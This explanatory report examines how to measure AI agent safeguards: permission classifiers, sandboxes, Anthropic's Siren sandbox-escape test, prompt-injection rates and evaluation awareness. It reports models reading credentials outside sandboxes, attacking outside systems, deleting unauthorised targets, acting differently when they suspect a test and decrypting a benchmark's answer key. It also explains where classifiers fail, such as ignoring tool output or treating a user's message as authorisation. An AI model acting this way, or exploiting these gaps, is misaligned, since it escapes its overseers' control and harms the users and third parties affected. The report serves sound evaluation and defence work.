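| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Requiring both a tester and the classifier to approve each command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

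Even when they were fresh, early in a session, testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Fatigue lowered that to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

The study probably underestimates careful reviewers. The testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. The study also avoided the classifier's main difficulty, which is judging what the user meant, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic didn't report false alarm rates for the testers or the classifier in this study, and a check that refused every command would have caught all 1,053. The result supports replacing habitual clicking with the classifier, but it doesn't show that the classifier is better than an engineer reviewing changes to their own production system.

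Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But people choose the mode to suit the work. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who turns off auto mode and checks every call himself when he works on production systems. If many users do this, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions even if both checks work equally well.

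People may be more useful as reviewers when they have fewer decisions to make. In the earlier example, someone who reviewed only the actions the classifier blocked would see 483 actions instead of 100,000, and one in six would be unwanted instead of one in 1,000. Companies can also require a person's approval for selected actions. One manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Experienced Claude Code users already divide their attention similarly. Anthropic found that they approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more often.

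### A classifier inside a sandbox

In the same example, 17 unwanted actions still get through, and the classifier does not limit the damage they do. For this reason, Willison objected that an AI-based check is no substitute for a sandbox. He also pointed out that the March defaults allowed an agent to install software packages that the project already listed. If an attacker has tampered with one of those packages, installing it is still what the user asked for, so comparing the action with the user's wishes gives a classifier no basis for blocking it.

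Anthropic later commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on three Claude models. No attack succeeded with auto mode on. But even without permission checks, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average, so the classifier had almost nothing to prevent in this test. Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

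Anthropic agrees with him that a sandbox is needed. It describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one", and its documentation warns users not to rely on auto mode instead of reviewing sensitive operations.

Claude Code can combine the classifier and the sandbox to control network access. A command that needs the network has to list the addresses it will contact. The classifier reviews the command and the addresses together, and if it approves, the sandbox allows access to only those addresses, and only for that command. The classifier could still wrongly approve an address, but the sandbox would block the rest of the network.

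## Testing whether the safeguards work

A developer who has trained the model, written the rules and put the agent in a sandbox with a classifier still doesn't know how many unwanted actions get past these safeguards combined. The error rates given so far each describe one safeguard, often on actions chosen to test it. To measure the combined effect, the developer has to give the agent tasks in which it might take unwanted actions, count how often it does, and switch safeguards on and off to see which ones make a difference.

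### Defining the violation and building the tasks

Developers should define what counts as a pass or a fail before they run a test, because once they have seen the runs they can easily choose a definition that makes the results look good. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* is about testing how chatbots affect their users, but most of its criteria suit agents too. The company looks for a precise definition of passing and failing, cases at several levels of severity, and a count of over-refusals as well as harmful responses.

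For the colleague's branch, a violation could be any command that would delete a branch on the shared server, unless the agent created the branch or the user named it. The deletion does little harm if the work is already in the main branch, but severe harm if the branch holds the only copy of a month's work, so the developer should count the severe cases separately. The developer should also record whether each command ran, to distinguish how often the model attempts deletions from how often the safeguards fail to stop them.

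Each task has to make the violation tempting. For example, the branch might conflict with the repair and the user might mention a deadline, but nothing in the task may authorise deleting the branch. The task must also leave the agent an acceptable option, such as repairing the code on a new branch or stopping to explain the conflict. Otherwise, the test would show only that the agent does what the task forces it to do.

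Each task that tempts the agent to delete a branch without being asked should have a second version in which the user names the branch and asks the agent to delete it. If a safeguard blocks the deletion in both versions, it is blocking deletions in general, including those the user wants.

As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex, multi-turn tests and at least 1,000 for simpler ones. It also advises testing through the product the claim is about. For a coding agent, that means using the real harness, because its permission checks are part of what the developer wants to measure.

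### Why single prompts and refusal rates mislead

In a paper of November 13, 2026, Anthropic argued that refusal rates and single-prompt tests can misrepresent a model's safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide scores very well on a test of refusals, but Anthropic considers it a failure to decline to engage with a user in crisis, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Tests that count only an agent's violations have the same flaw.

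Single prompts are a poor test because people often obtain harmful help gradually. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's example of a user who slowly presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a widowed relative. Each question may look harmless unless it is read with the rest of the conversation. Anthropic therefore has one model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model writes. A conversation fails if any reply is inappropriate. This standard is strict because, if 2% of replies are bad and the errors are independent, about 18% of ten-reply conversations fail.

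In spring 2026, the networking and security company Cisco tested 15 commercial models with both single-prompt and multi-turn attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% over several turns. The rates for the Claude models rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate on single prompts but the lowest of all the models, about 8%, over several turns. Because the models rank differently on the two tests, a buyer can't estimate multi-turn rates by adding a margin to single-prompt scores.

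Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in alarming results, and it tested for harmful text rather than actions. But the gaps are large, and testing rules don't yet address them. Cisco notes in *proprietary problems* (2026) that the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, call for adversarial testing without specifying whether to use single prompts or whole conversations.

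OpenAI observes in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A coding agent takes many steps in a test even if the user writes only once. But a test with one user message can't reproduce some of the mistakes about consent that caused auto mode's misses, such as treating approval of one action as approval of the next. To provoke that mistake, a simulated programmer has to approve deleting one branch and later ask for something that a second deletion would make easier.

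### Running the safeguards separately and together

The developer first runs the agent without safeguards to learn how many unwanted actions there are to prevent. If there are almost none, as in the prompt injection test of auto mode, later runs with safeguards show little about how well the safeguards work.

The next step is to run the same tasks with each safeguard alone, and then with all of them together. Suppose the agent deletes the colleague's branch in 200 of 1,000 tasks when it has no safeguards. A written rule alone reduces this to 60, a classifier alone to 40, and both together to 25. The classifier prevents 160 deletions by itself, but only 35 more when added to the rule. If it also stops 30 acceptable tasks, that is about one for every five deletions it prevents by itself, but nearly one for every deletion it prevents when added to the rule. A developer who tested the classifier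 only by itself would therefore overestimate how much it helps alongside the rule.

Filters have to be tested in live runs because, as Ray showed, blocking an action can change what the agent does next. Replaying old runs through a filter shows only whether it would have stopped the violations already recorded.

Test runs without safeguards can cause harm. After its agents broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access. It also built a classifier that monitors for attempts to probe or escape the test environment. When the classifier detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. But a developer who wants to know what an agent does after leaving a sandbox can't end the test at the first escape attempt, and so has to put the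 weakened sandbox inside a second, secure one.

Code can detect a deleted branch, but another model usually judges whether the agent interpreted the user's message reasonably. Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that such judges may overlook harmful content, favour longer answers and prefer models from their own developer. People should therefore grade a random sample of runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the developer should publish how often the two agree. The sample has to include runs that the judge passed, because any violations it missed will be among them.

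### Siren: a sandbox with a way out

Anthropic used much of this procedure in Siren, a test of whether agents leave a sandbox without permission. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, November 24, 2026) describes 26 sandboxes, ranging from light containers to full virtual machines, each built with a known flaw that was easy to find. The test therefore measured whether the model would leave rather than how skilled it was at finding a way out.

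Every run begins with a routine system-administration task. Something that would help with it, such as an important file, a credential or an imitation of an internet service, is outside the sandbox. Some tasks are impossible to finish from inside, so the acceptable response is to stop and report the problem. Extra text tells the model to search thoroughly or stresses the urgency, but never permits it to leave. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) explains that Claude wrote and tested these texts, and that AI judges discarded any that were unrealistic or amounted to permission to leave. The sandboxes, tasks, bait and texts combine to make more than 1,700 scenarios.

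Siren records three things:

- whether the model looked at, or tried to access, anything outside the sandbox
- whether it used the bait
- whether it used the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows, which Anthropic calls misaligned use

Six Claude models ran the scenarios without the safeguards of the released products. Misaligned use occurred in 25.8% of scenarios with Claude Mythos 5 and 12.7% with Mythos 5.1. It occurred in 0.6% to 1.6% with the four most recent models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case, in which the agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and runs a command with it, convinced that the task allows this. This belief doesn't excuse the action, because the standard is what a reasonable reader would accept.

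The recent models still reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but went on to misaligned use in only about 2% to 8% of those cases. They mostly just looked, which may do no harm if they open an unfamiliar folder but is already a serious breach if they read a file of customers' medical records.

Anthropic can't fully explain why the recent models did better. It credits part of the improvement to training that discourages crossing boundaries, but says this doesn't fully explain Mythos 5.2's result. Successive models differ in too many ways for comparing them to isolate one cause. In its November paper, Anthropic distinguishes such observational tests from causal ones, in which the researcher changes one thing and measures the effect. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also ran causal tests. They removed parts of the tempting text and found that phrases encouraging a wide search may have prompted some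 of the attempts to reach outside the sandbox, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説*.

They also added safeguards to the same models:

| Safeguard added | Result |
|---|---|
| Description of the sandbox and six rules | 68–96% fewer scenarios in which the model reached outside |
| Tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox | Rate of reaching outside 7 to 33 percentage points lower |
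| Reporting tool, plus a tool showing earlier reports | Recent models reached outside in 1.1–10% of scenarios |
| Auto mode's classifier, on replayed runs with misaligned use | Blocked the first command aimed at the bait in 96–100% of cases |
| Rules, tools and classifier together | Misaligned use in 0% of scenarios for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5 |

The rules forbid, among other things, reading the host computer's files outside the workspace, using credentials unrelated to the task and sending data to unpermitted destinations. They also tell the model to stop and report when it needs access it doesn't have. With these rules, the recent models reached outside in at most about 2% of scenarios. Writing down the limits is therefore well worth the small effort, in line with what Qu and colleagues found for overeager coding agents.

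The rules did much less to make Mythos 5 safe, since it still reached outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios. Because the rules reduced every model's rate by at least 68%, Mythos 5 must have done so in roughly three quarters of scenarios or more without them. Readers can learn little about the remaining danger from a percentage reduction unless the developer also gives the rate before or after.

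The classifier's result probably overstates how well it works, because O'Rahilly and Kaviani had tuned it on the same runs. Anthropic warns that it could do worse on new ones. A developer can set some scenarios aside before tuning and test on those. With a test like Siren, whole sandboxes would be better, because scenarios in one sandbox share the same flaw. The replay also covered only shell commands, whereas some of Claude Code's tools, including its file readers, bypass the classifier.

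With every safeguard on, two of the models completed about nine percentage points fewer of the tasks that were possible without leaving the sandbox. That loss is considerable for an agent that already behaves well but modest for Mythos 5, which had misused the bait in a quarter of scenarios. Anthropic still recommends repairing the sandbox, because the safeguards only make an agent less likely to leave. Starting with Haiku 5.5, it considers Siren results when deciding on a release and includes them in its system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. But it cautions that the rates aren't estimates of how often agents leave sandboxes in ordinary use, because the scenarios were built to tempt them.

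### How precise a measured rate is

A test covers only a sample of what an agent might do, and another sample would give a somewhat different rate. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Over many repeated tests, about 95% of such ranges contain the true rate. One good method is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

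Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Auto mode missed 9 of 52 overeager actions, so p is 0.173, which gives the range of about 9% to 30% mentioned earlier. At the same miss rate, 200 actions would have given a range of 13% to 23%, and 1,000 a range of 15% to 20%. To halve the width of the interval, a developer needs about four times as many cases.

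If a test produces no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This rule of three comes from the chance of seeing no failures when the true rate is p, which is (1 − p)ⁿ and falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | True rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Anthropic suggests a minimum of 100 items for complex tests, but a perfect score on 100 items is still compatible with a 3% failure rate. That rate may be acceptable when a failure means deleting temporary files, but not when it means deleting a production database.

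The same rule applies when people check an automated judge. Suppose the judge finds violations in 20 of 1,700 runs, and people read a random 300 of the remaining 1,680 without finding another. Up to about 1% of the 1,680, or 17 runs, could still contain a violation, which would almost double the total.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated runs of the same scenario are not. The Trajectory Labs test of auto mode repeated 72 scenarios for a total of 2,160 runs, and no attack succeeded. If the runs were independent, the true success rate of attacks would be at most about 0.14%. But if each scenario always turns out the same way, there are only 72 trials, and the limit is about 4%. The 0.14% limit may hold for those 72 attacks, but 4% is safer for untried ones.

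Siren has a similar limitation because its 1,700 scenarios use only 26 sandboxes, or about 65 scenarios per sandbox. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent trials by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. If the results are independent (ρ = 0), a rate of 0% in 1,700 scenarios means an upper limit of about 0.2% on the true rate. If ρ is only 0.1, the scenarios are equivalent to about 230 independent trials, and the limit rises to 1.3%. The fall from 25.8% to almost nothing is far too large to be due to chance in either case, but a difference between two recent models with rates of 0.6% and 1.6% could well be due to chance.

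### When safeguards miss the same actions

If either of two safeguards can block an action, it gets through only when both miss it:

combined miss rate = first safeguard's miss rate × share of those misses that the second also misses

When two safeguards fail independently, their combined miss rate is the product of their individual miss rates. A classifier that misses 17% of unwanted actions and a second check that misses 10% would together miss 1.7%. But both may fail for the same reason, such as a vague message that looks like consent. If the second check misses 60% of the actions the classifier missed, the combined rate is 0.17 × 0.60, or 10.2%, which is six times 1.7%.

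That is slightly worse than the second check's own 10% miss rate, which is possible only if the 10% was measured on a different, easier set of actions. On the same set, two safeguards together can't miss more than the better one misses alone. The developer therefore has to test both on the same actions before multiplying their miss rates.

Anthropic's study of paid testers includes a real example. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier allowed 11.0%. If these errors were independent, 9.5% of the commands would have got past both. The actual figure was 10.4%, because the testers approved 95% of the commands that the classifier missed. The difference is small only because the testers caught so few of the dangerous commands.

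Safeguards are more likely to fail together when they depend on the same model or the same information. A written rule and a reporting tool both rely on the agent to cooperate, so an agent that ignores one may ignore the other. A network block doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the user's message, so it can stop an upload that a classifier wrongly allowed. The developer can measure the overlap between two safeguards by running the second on 100 actions that the first missed. That sample is large enough to tell whether the second misses 10% of them or 60%.

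### When the model suspects a test

All these calculations depend on the agent behaving in the test as it would at work. A model may act differently if it recognizes that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In Siren, the four recent models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be being tested in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic also reports that the model voiced this suspicion significantly more than earlier models did.

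The recent models suspected a test more often and misused the bait less often. They may have behaved well because they thought someone was watching, or the same training may have produced both changes. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell which explanation is right.

The published figures show that voiced suspicion of being tested can't by itself explain the improvement. Each recent model voiced no suspicion in at least 33% of scenarios, and at most 1.6% of scenarios ended in misaligned use. Even if all the misaligned use occurred in scenarios without voiced suspicion, the rate there would be just under 5%, compared with the 12.7% that Mythos 5.1 averaged over all its scenarios. However, a model may also suspect a test without mentioning it.

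The figures don't show how often the model would reach outside if it believed a scenario was real. It reached outside in 32% of scenarios and voiced suspicion in 67%, so it could have reached outside in nearly every scenario that it took to be real.

A model might also behave worse when it suspects that it is being tested. O'Rahilly has said that in other experiments at Anthropic, Claude sometimes kept to its limits better when it thought the situation was real, according to *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026). The break-in of January 2026 fits this pattern. During a cybersecurity exercise, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked an outside organisation's machine, harvested credentials and changed system settings. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that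 the model considered in only 1% of its reasoning blocks that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party. When Anthropic questioned it later, the model always described the machine as part of the exercise. But this is a single case, and it came to light because the model behaved badly, so it can't show how often suspicion has this effect.

A developer can check whether suspicion of being tested affects a model's behavior by making the same task look more or less real. One version of the branch task could use invented names and an empty project history, and another a copy of a real repository with years of commits. If the model voices suspicion less often in the realistic version and deletes the branch more often, the deletion rate from the artificial version is too low. A model may also suspect a test without saying so, which has to be measured separately. In *UK AISI Alignment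 Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examine both whether models can distinguish tests from real use and whether they tend to. A model that can but doesn't tend to could start acting on the difference after further training, so a developer should repeat the comparison for each new version.

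## Why published safety claims cannot be compared

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of overreaching actions. In April, Ji and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich reported that it missed 81% (115 of 142). It missed 70% of the overreaching actions that reached the classifier. Both results may be correct, even though the tests covered the same product.

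Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests that an engineer might type, such as deleting old branches or cancelling a stale computing job. For each request, they listed the targets the user had authorised and those the agent had to leave alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out each request once in a simulated system with auto mode on, and attempted 253 changes in total. They counted a miss whenever auto mode let through a change to an unauthorised target.

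### Where the gap comes from

The two figures differ partly because the tests counted different actions. Anthropic's 17% covers only actions that the classifier checked, while the 81% also includes edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without running the classifier.

| Actions counted | Unwanted | Missed | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits in the project | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0% |
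| Actions the classifier reviewed | 91 | 64 | 70% | 32% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81% | 20% |

Leaving out the file edits narrows the gap between the two results by only 11 of its 64 percentage points. The edits are also partly a product of the simulation. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited the file where the simulated system listed its jobs or stored objects. Removing a line from a local file wouldn't normally delete anything from a company's cloud storage. It could in projects whose files define the company's servers, which are the kind Ji and colleagues have in mind.

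The choice of tasks probably explains most of the rest. Anthropic's 52 actions had all looked wrong to somebody, whereas Ji and colleagues put forbidden targets beside permitted ones. For example, a user might authorise cancelling job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s. The classifier doesn't see tool output, so it often cannot check which of two similar names belongs to the user. It missed 17 of 22 unwanted actions in the branch tasks, where the agent used ordinary Git commands that the classifier reviewed.

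Vague wording made only a modest difference. The classifier's miss rate was 81% when the user gave an explicit command and 88% when the user only hinted, with no steady trend in between. It was 78% when a request covered a wide group of targets and 94% when the request named a single target. Ji and colleagues suggest that deleting many things at once looks more suspicious than deleting one, which looks routine, though the mix of tasks also differed between these groups.

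Labelling errors can't explain the gap. Claude Opus labelled the actions using the fixed lists, and a person who checked 50 of the labels disagreed with six. At that rate, about 30 of the 253 labels would be disputed. Even if every correction favoured auto mode, it would still have missed about 69% of unwanted actions.

A difference in version probably explains little of the gap between the two results either, since Ji and colleagues tested auto mode soon after Anthropic published its figures. But Anthropic has since changed the classifier's rules, its underlying model and the information it receives, so neither rate describes the current product.

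### What each figure supports

Anthropic's figure supports the claim that auto mode stopped about five in six of the overreaching actions its employees had noticed and missed the other 17%. Ji and colleagues describe the 17% as a rate on production traffic, but only the false alarm rate was measured on such traffic, using 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

The result shows that the classifier is poor at distinguishing a permitted target from a similar one that is off limits, and that auto mode added little on tasks that require this distinction. The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely without auto mode and 42 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

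A company's own miss rate depends on what its agents encounter, so it can't use either figure as an estimate. If 20% of its agents' unwanted actions resembled the ones the classifier reviewed in the independent test, and the rest resembled Anthropic's, the classifier would miss about 28%. If half did, it would miss about 44%.

Ji and colleagues say that their rates and Anthropic's are not directly comparable. Anthropic does not appear to have replied. Its August announcement reports several newer tests of auto mode but doesn't mention the one by Ji and colleagues.

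### What a reader must know before comparing two rates

Any two published rates can differ for similar reasons. To compare them, a reader needs eight pieces of information about each, and differences in most of these can each change a rate severalfold.

| Item | What to find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the violation | Which behaviour counts? | In Siren, recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in 21–32% of scenarios but misused what they found in 0.6–1.6% |
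| Denominator | What is the rate a share of? | Auto mode missed 81% of all unwanted actions, but 70% of those the classifier reviewed |
| Task selection | Did the tester collect ordinary cases or write difficult ones? | The classifier missed 17% of noticed overreach and 70% in the independent test |
| Number of attempts | How many tries does each case allow? | Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 5–6% with 100 |
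| Safeguards | Which ones were on? | Prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with automatic review |
| Version | Which model and harness ran? | Misuse in Siren fell from 25.8% with Mythos 5 to 12.7% with Mythos 5.1 |
| Grader | Who decided what was a violation? | A person disagreed with the model judge on 6 of 50 actions in the independent test |
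| Sample size | How many cases were there? | A 17% miss rate on 52 actions is compatible with a true rate of 9–30% |

Denominators can differ even within one study. *Ajar* (2026), which compares defences for agents, tests auto mode by instructing the agent to propose particular actions. The agent sometimes didn't comply, and those cases were excluded from auto mode's results but counted in the results for the other defences. Putting the instruction in the user's message instead of the system prompt affected the results even more. Auto mode then allowed every action, presumably because it treated the message as authorisation.

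Results published under a familiar product name can also come from a different version of the product. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports results for "Claude Code Auto Mode" with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. That tests Anthropic's rules and software but not the product most customers use. *Permission Denied* (2026) handles a similar problem well. It ran most Claude models on one version of Claude Code, but that version could not run the newer Claude Opus 5. It tested that model on a later version and recorded the exception in its published data, so readers can allow for it.

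Even a detailed report can leave out how many runs a result is based on. Anthropic says that auto mode's fast filter missed 6.6% of 52 actions, or about 3.4. The fraction suggests that Anthropic averaged several runs, but its account doesn't say so.

### How repeated attempts change a rate

An attacker whose first prompt injection fails can try another. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

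1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7 come from a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The reported success rate is 0.1% for one attempt and 5–6% after 100. If attempts were independent, a rate of 0.1% would give 9.5% after 100, and the attacker's ability to adapt between attempts should push that higher. Rounding could explain the lower figure, since a rate of 0.06% per attempt gives 5.8%. Alternatively, attacks may succeed easily in a few scenarios and fail every time in most others.

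Attack success rates cannot be compared directly when developers allow different numbers of attempts. Suppose one developer reports that 1% of attacks succeed in a single attempt, and another reports that 5% succeed within 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, 63% of attacks on the first developer's model would succeed within 100 attempts, compared with 5% for the second.

Which number matters depends on how the customer uses the agent. Strangers get thousands of chances to attack an assistant that reads incoming email, but few to attack a coding agent that works only in a private repository.

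### How two developers report the same behaviour

OpenAI and Anthropic both test whether an agent goes beyond its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Anthropic uses Siren, while OpenAI built its own test after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI reports in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

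| Item | OpenAI's launch announcement | Anthropic's account of Siren |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the violation | Going beyond the authorised target | Three measures, from reaching outside the sandbox to misusing what is there |
| Denominator | Cases | Scenarios |
| Task selection | Difficult or impossible tasks | Routine administration tasks in 26 flawed sandboxes, some of them impossible |
| Safeguards | Off for GPT-5.6 Sol, not specified for Astra | Off, then on in several combinations |
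| Version | Two named models | Six named models |
| Sample size | Not given with the rates | More than 1,700 scenarios |
| Result for recent models | 0% | 21–32% reached outside, 0.6–1.6% misused the bait |

The comparable figure for Claude is 21–32% if OpenAI counts any step outside the target, which makes Astra look far better, but only 0.6–1.6% if OpenAI counts just serious misuse, in which case the difference may be negligible. To rank the two companies, a reader would also need to know how often each model tried each task and who graded the runs.

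Another test ranked OpenAI's two models in the opposite order. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off. The model completed an unrequested simulated attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported in September 2026. This test counted completed attacks, so a more capable model could score worse without attempting more of them. A reader who saw only one of the two tests could draw the wrong conclusion about which model was safer.

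The summaries in the system cards offer even less to compare. OpenAI's card describes Astra as "significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions or ones that lose data. The newer card for GPT-6.2, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, describes that model as similar to Astra on most alignment tests. Anthropic's June 2026 card rates Claude Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview, and says it still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions. These comparisons mostly rank a model against earlier models from the same company, and none of them gives a rate.

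Anthropic's full card for Mythos Preview has three separate evaluations of destructive or reckless actions: one in simulated systems, one based on Claude Code transcripts and one from an automated audit. But the reader still has to check which configuration each result describes. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for September covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

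### Running one test on several developers' models

Giving different models the same test removes many of these differences. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. But The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic acknowledged its setup might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially on tasks with external tools. A model may perform poorly in an unfamiliar setup for reasons unrelated to safety.

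The Trajectory Labs test of prompt injection comes closer to a fair comparison, because it used the same scenarios and browser tools for OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code. No attack succeeded against Claude in auto mode, but 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic review. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, which if anything should have favoured OpenAI.

Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results. It noted that OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic review the week before, which could change the outcome. The common browser tools also left out safeguards that each company builds into its own browser extension. The results therefore only compare two particular versions under one kind of attack, and they don't cover accidental overreach.

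### What developers commit to publishing

Since 2024, many developers have published safety frameworks, which are their policies for assessing and limiting severe risks. A framework could commit its developer to report test results in a form that others can check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

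Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Transparency scores ranged from 0% to 77%. A developer that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 developers would score 54% overall, which means much of the shortfall doesn't depend on unsolved research problems.

The scores measure what a company has written in its framework, and the company can publish more or less than it promised there. A high transparency score also doesn't make two developers' results comparable, because each can keep its promises using its own definitions and tasks. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks often use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its promises.

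### Reasons for withholding data

A developer might withhold data to keep others from misusing a working attack. After the credential-theft exercise of February 2026, Anthropic's staff shared the malicious prompt on the company's internal chat. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's own agents read that chat. The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold the text of an attack, but not the number of attacks or their success rate. It hardly applies to accidental overreach, since an attacker learns nothing from a request to clean up old branches. Ji and colleagues published all their prompts.

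Developers can reasonably withhold a classifier's code and training details as trade secrets, although this secrecy meant that *Ajar* could test auto mode only inside Claude Code and lost some cases as a result. But a miss rate reveals little about how a classifier works, and its denominator reveals even less. A developer should keep transcripts of real sessions private because they contain customers' code, but it could still publish how many unwanted actions it found per 100,000 reviewed. Customers need that figure to work out how many blocks are justified.

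The best reason for keeping test tasks private is that models learn from public text, so a model may do well on a published test because it has seen the answers. Anthropic has observed Claude searching a project's history for the answers to a coding test and, in another case, identifying the benchmark it was taking and decrypting the answer key.

A developer can still tune its safeguards on tasks it hides from the public, as Anthropic did with the classifier it tested in Siren. It is better for an outsider to hold some of the tasks, as Apollo Research did when it retested auto mode. A developer can also publish a few sample tasks and release the rest once it stops using the test.

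Publishing can also create legal risk. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A vague promise is harder to break than a precise one, so the law may discourage the precise commitments that would make it useful. This concern is weaker for test results, because a developer that reports last month's miss rate isn't promising anything about future rates. A published rate could still help a customer sue after an accident, by showing that the developer knew about the risk. This gives the developer a motive to withhold the rate, though customers have little reason to accept that.

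None of the four reasons justifies leaving out the definition of a violation, the denominator, the sample size or the list of safeguards that were on. A developer can publish all of these without releasing any tasks or transcripts.

### Whether silence is bad news

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that when a seller knows a product's quality and can prove it, buyers should treat the seller's silence as a sign of poor quality.

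Suppose five developers have safeguards with miss rates of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. Buyers know these five rates but not which developer has which. If every developer stays silent, buyers expect the average, 31%. The three developers with lower rates gain by publishing. Buyers then know that a silent developer has a rate of 40% or 80%, and expect 60%. Now the developer with 40% gains by publishing too. Buyers can then infer that the one developer still silent has a rate of 80%.

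The argument assumes that:

- buyers know the seller has the information
- publishing costs nothing
- buyers can verify what the seller publishes
- buyers agree on what counts as better, and notice when a seller is silent

Buyers often don't know whether a developer has any safety test results. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its v3.2 model, the system card didn't mention any pre-release safety evaluations. As Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out, DeepSeek may have run them without publishing the results, but outsiders have no way to know.

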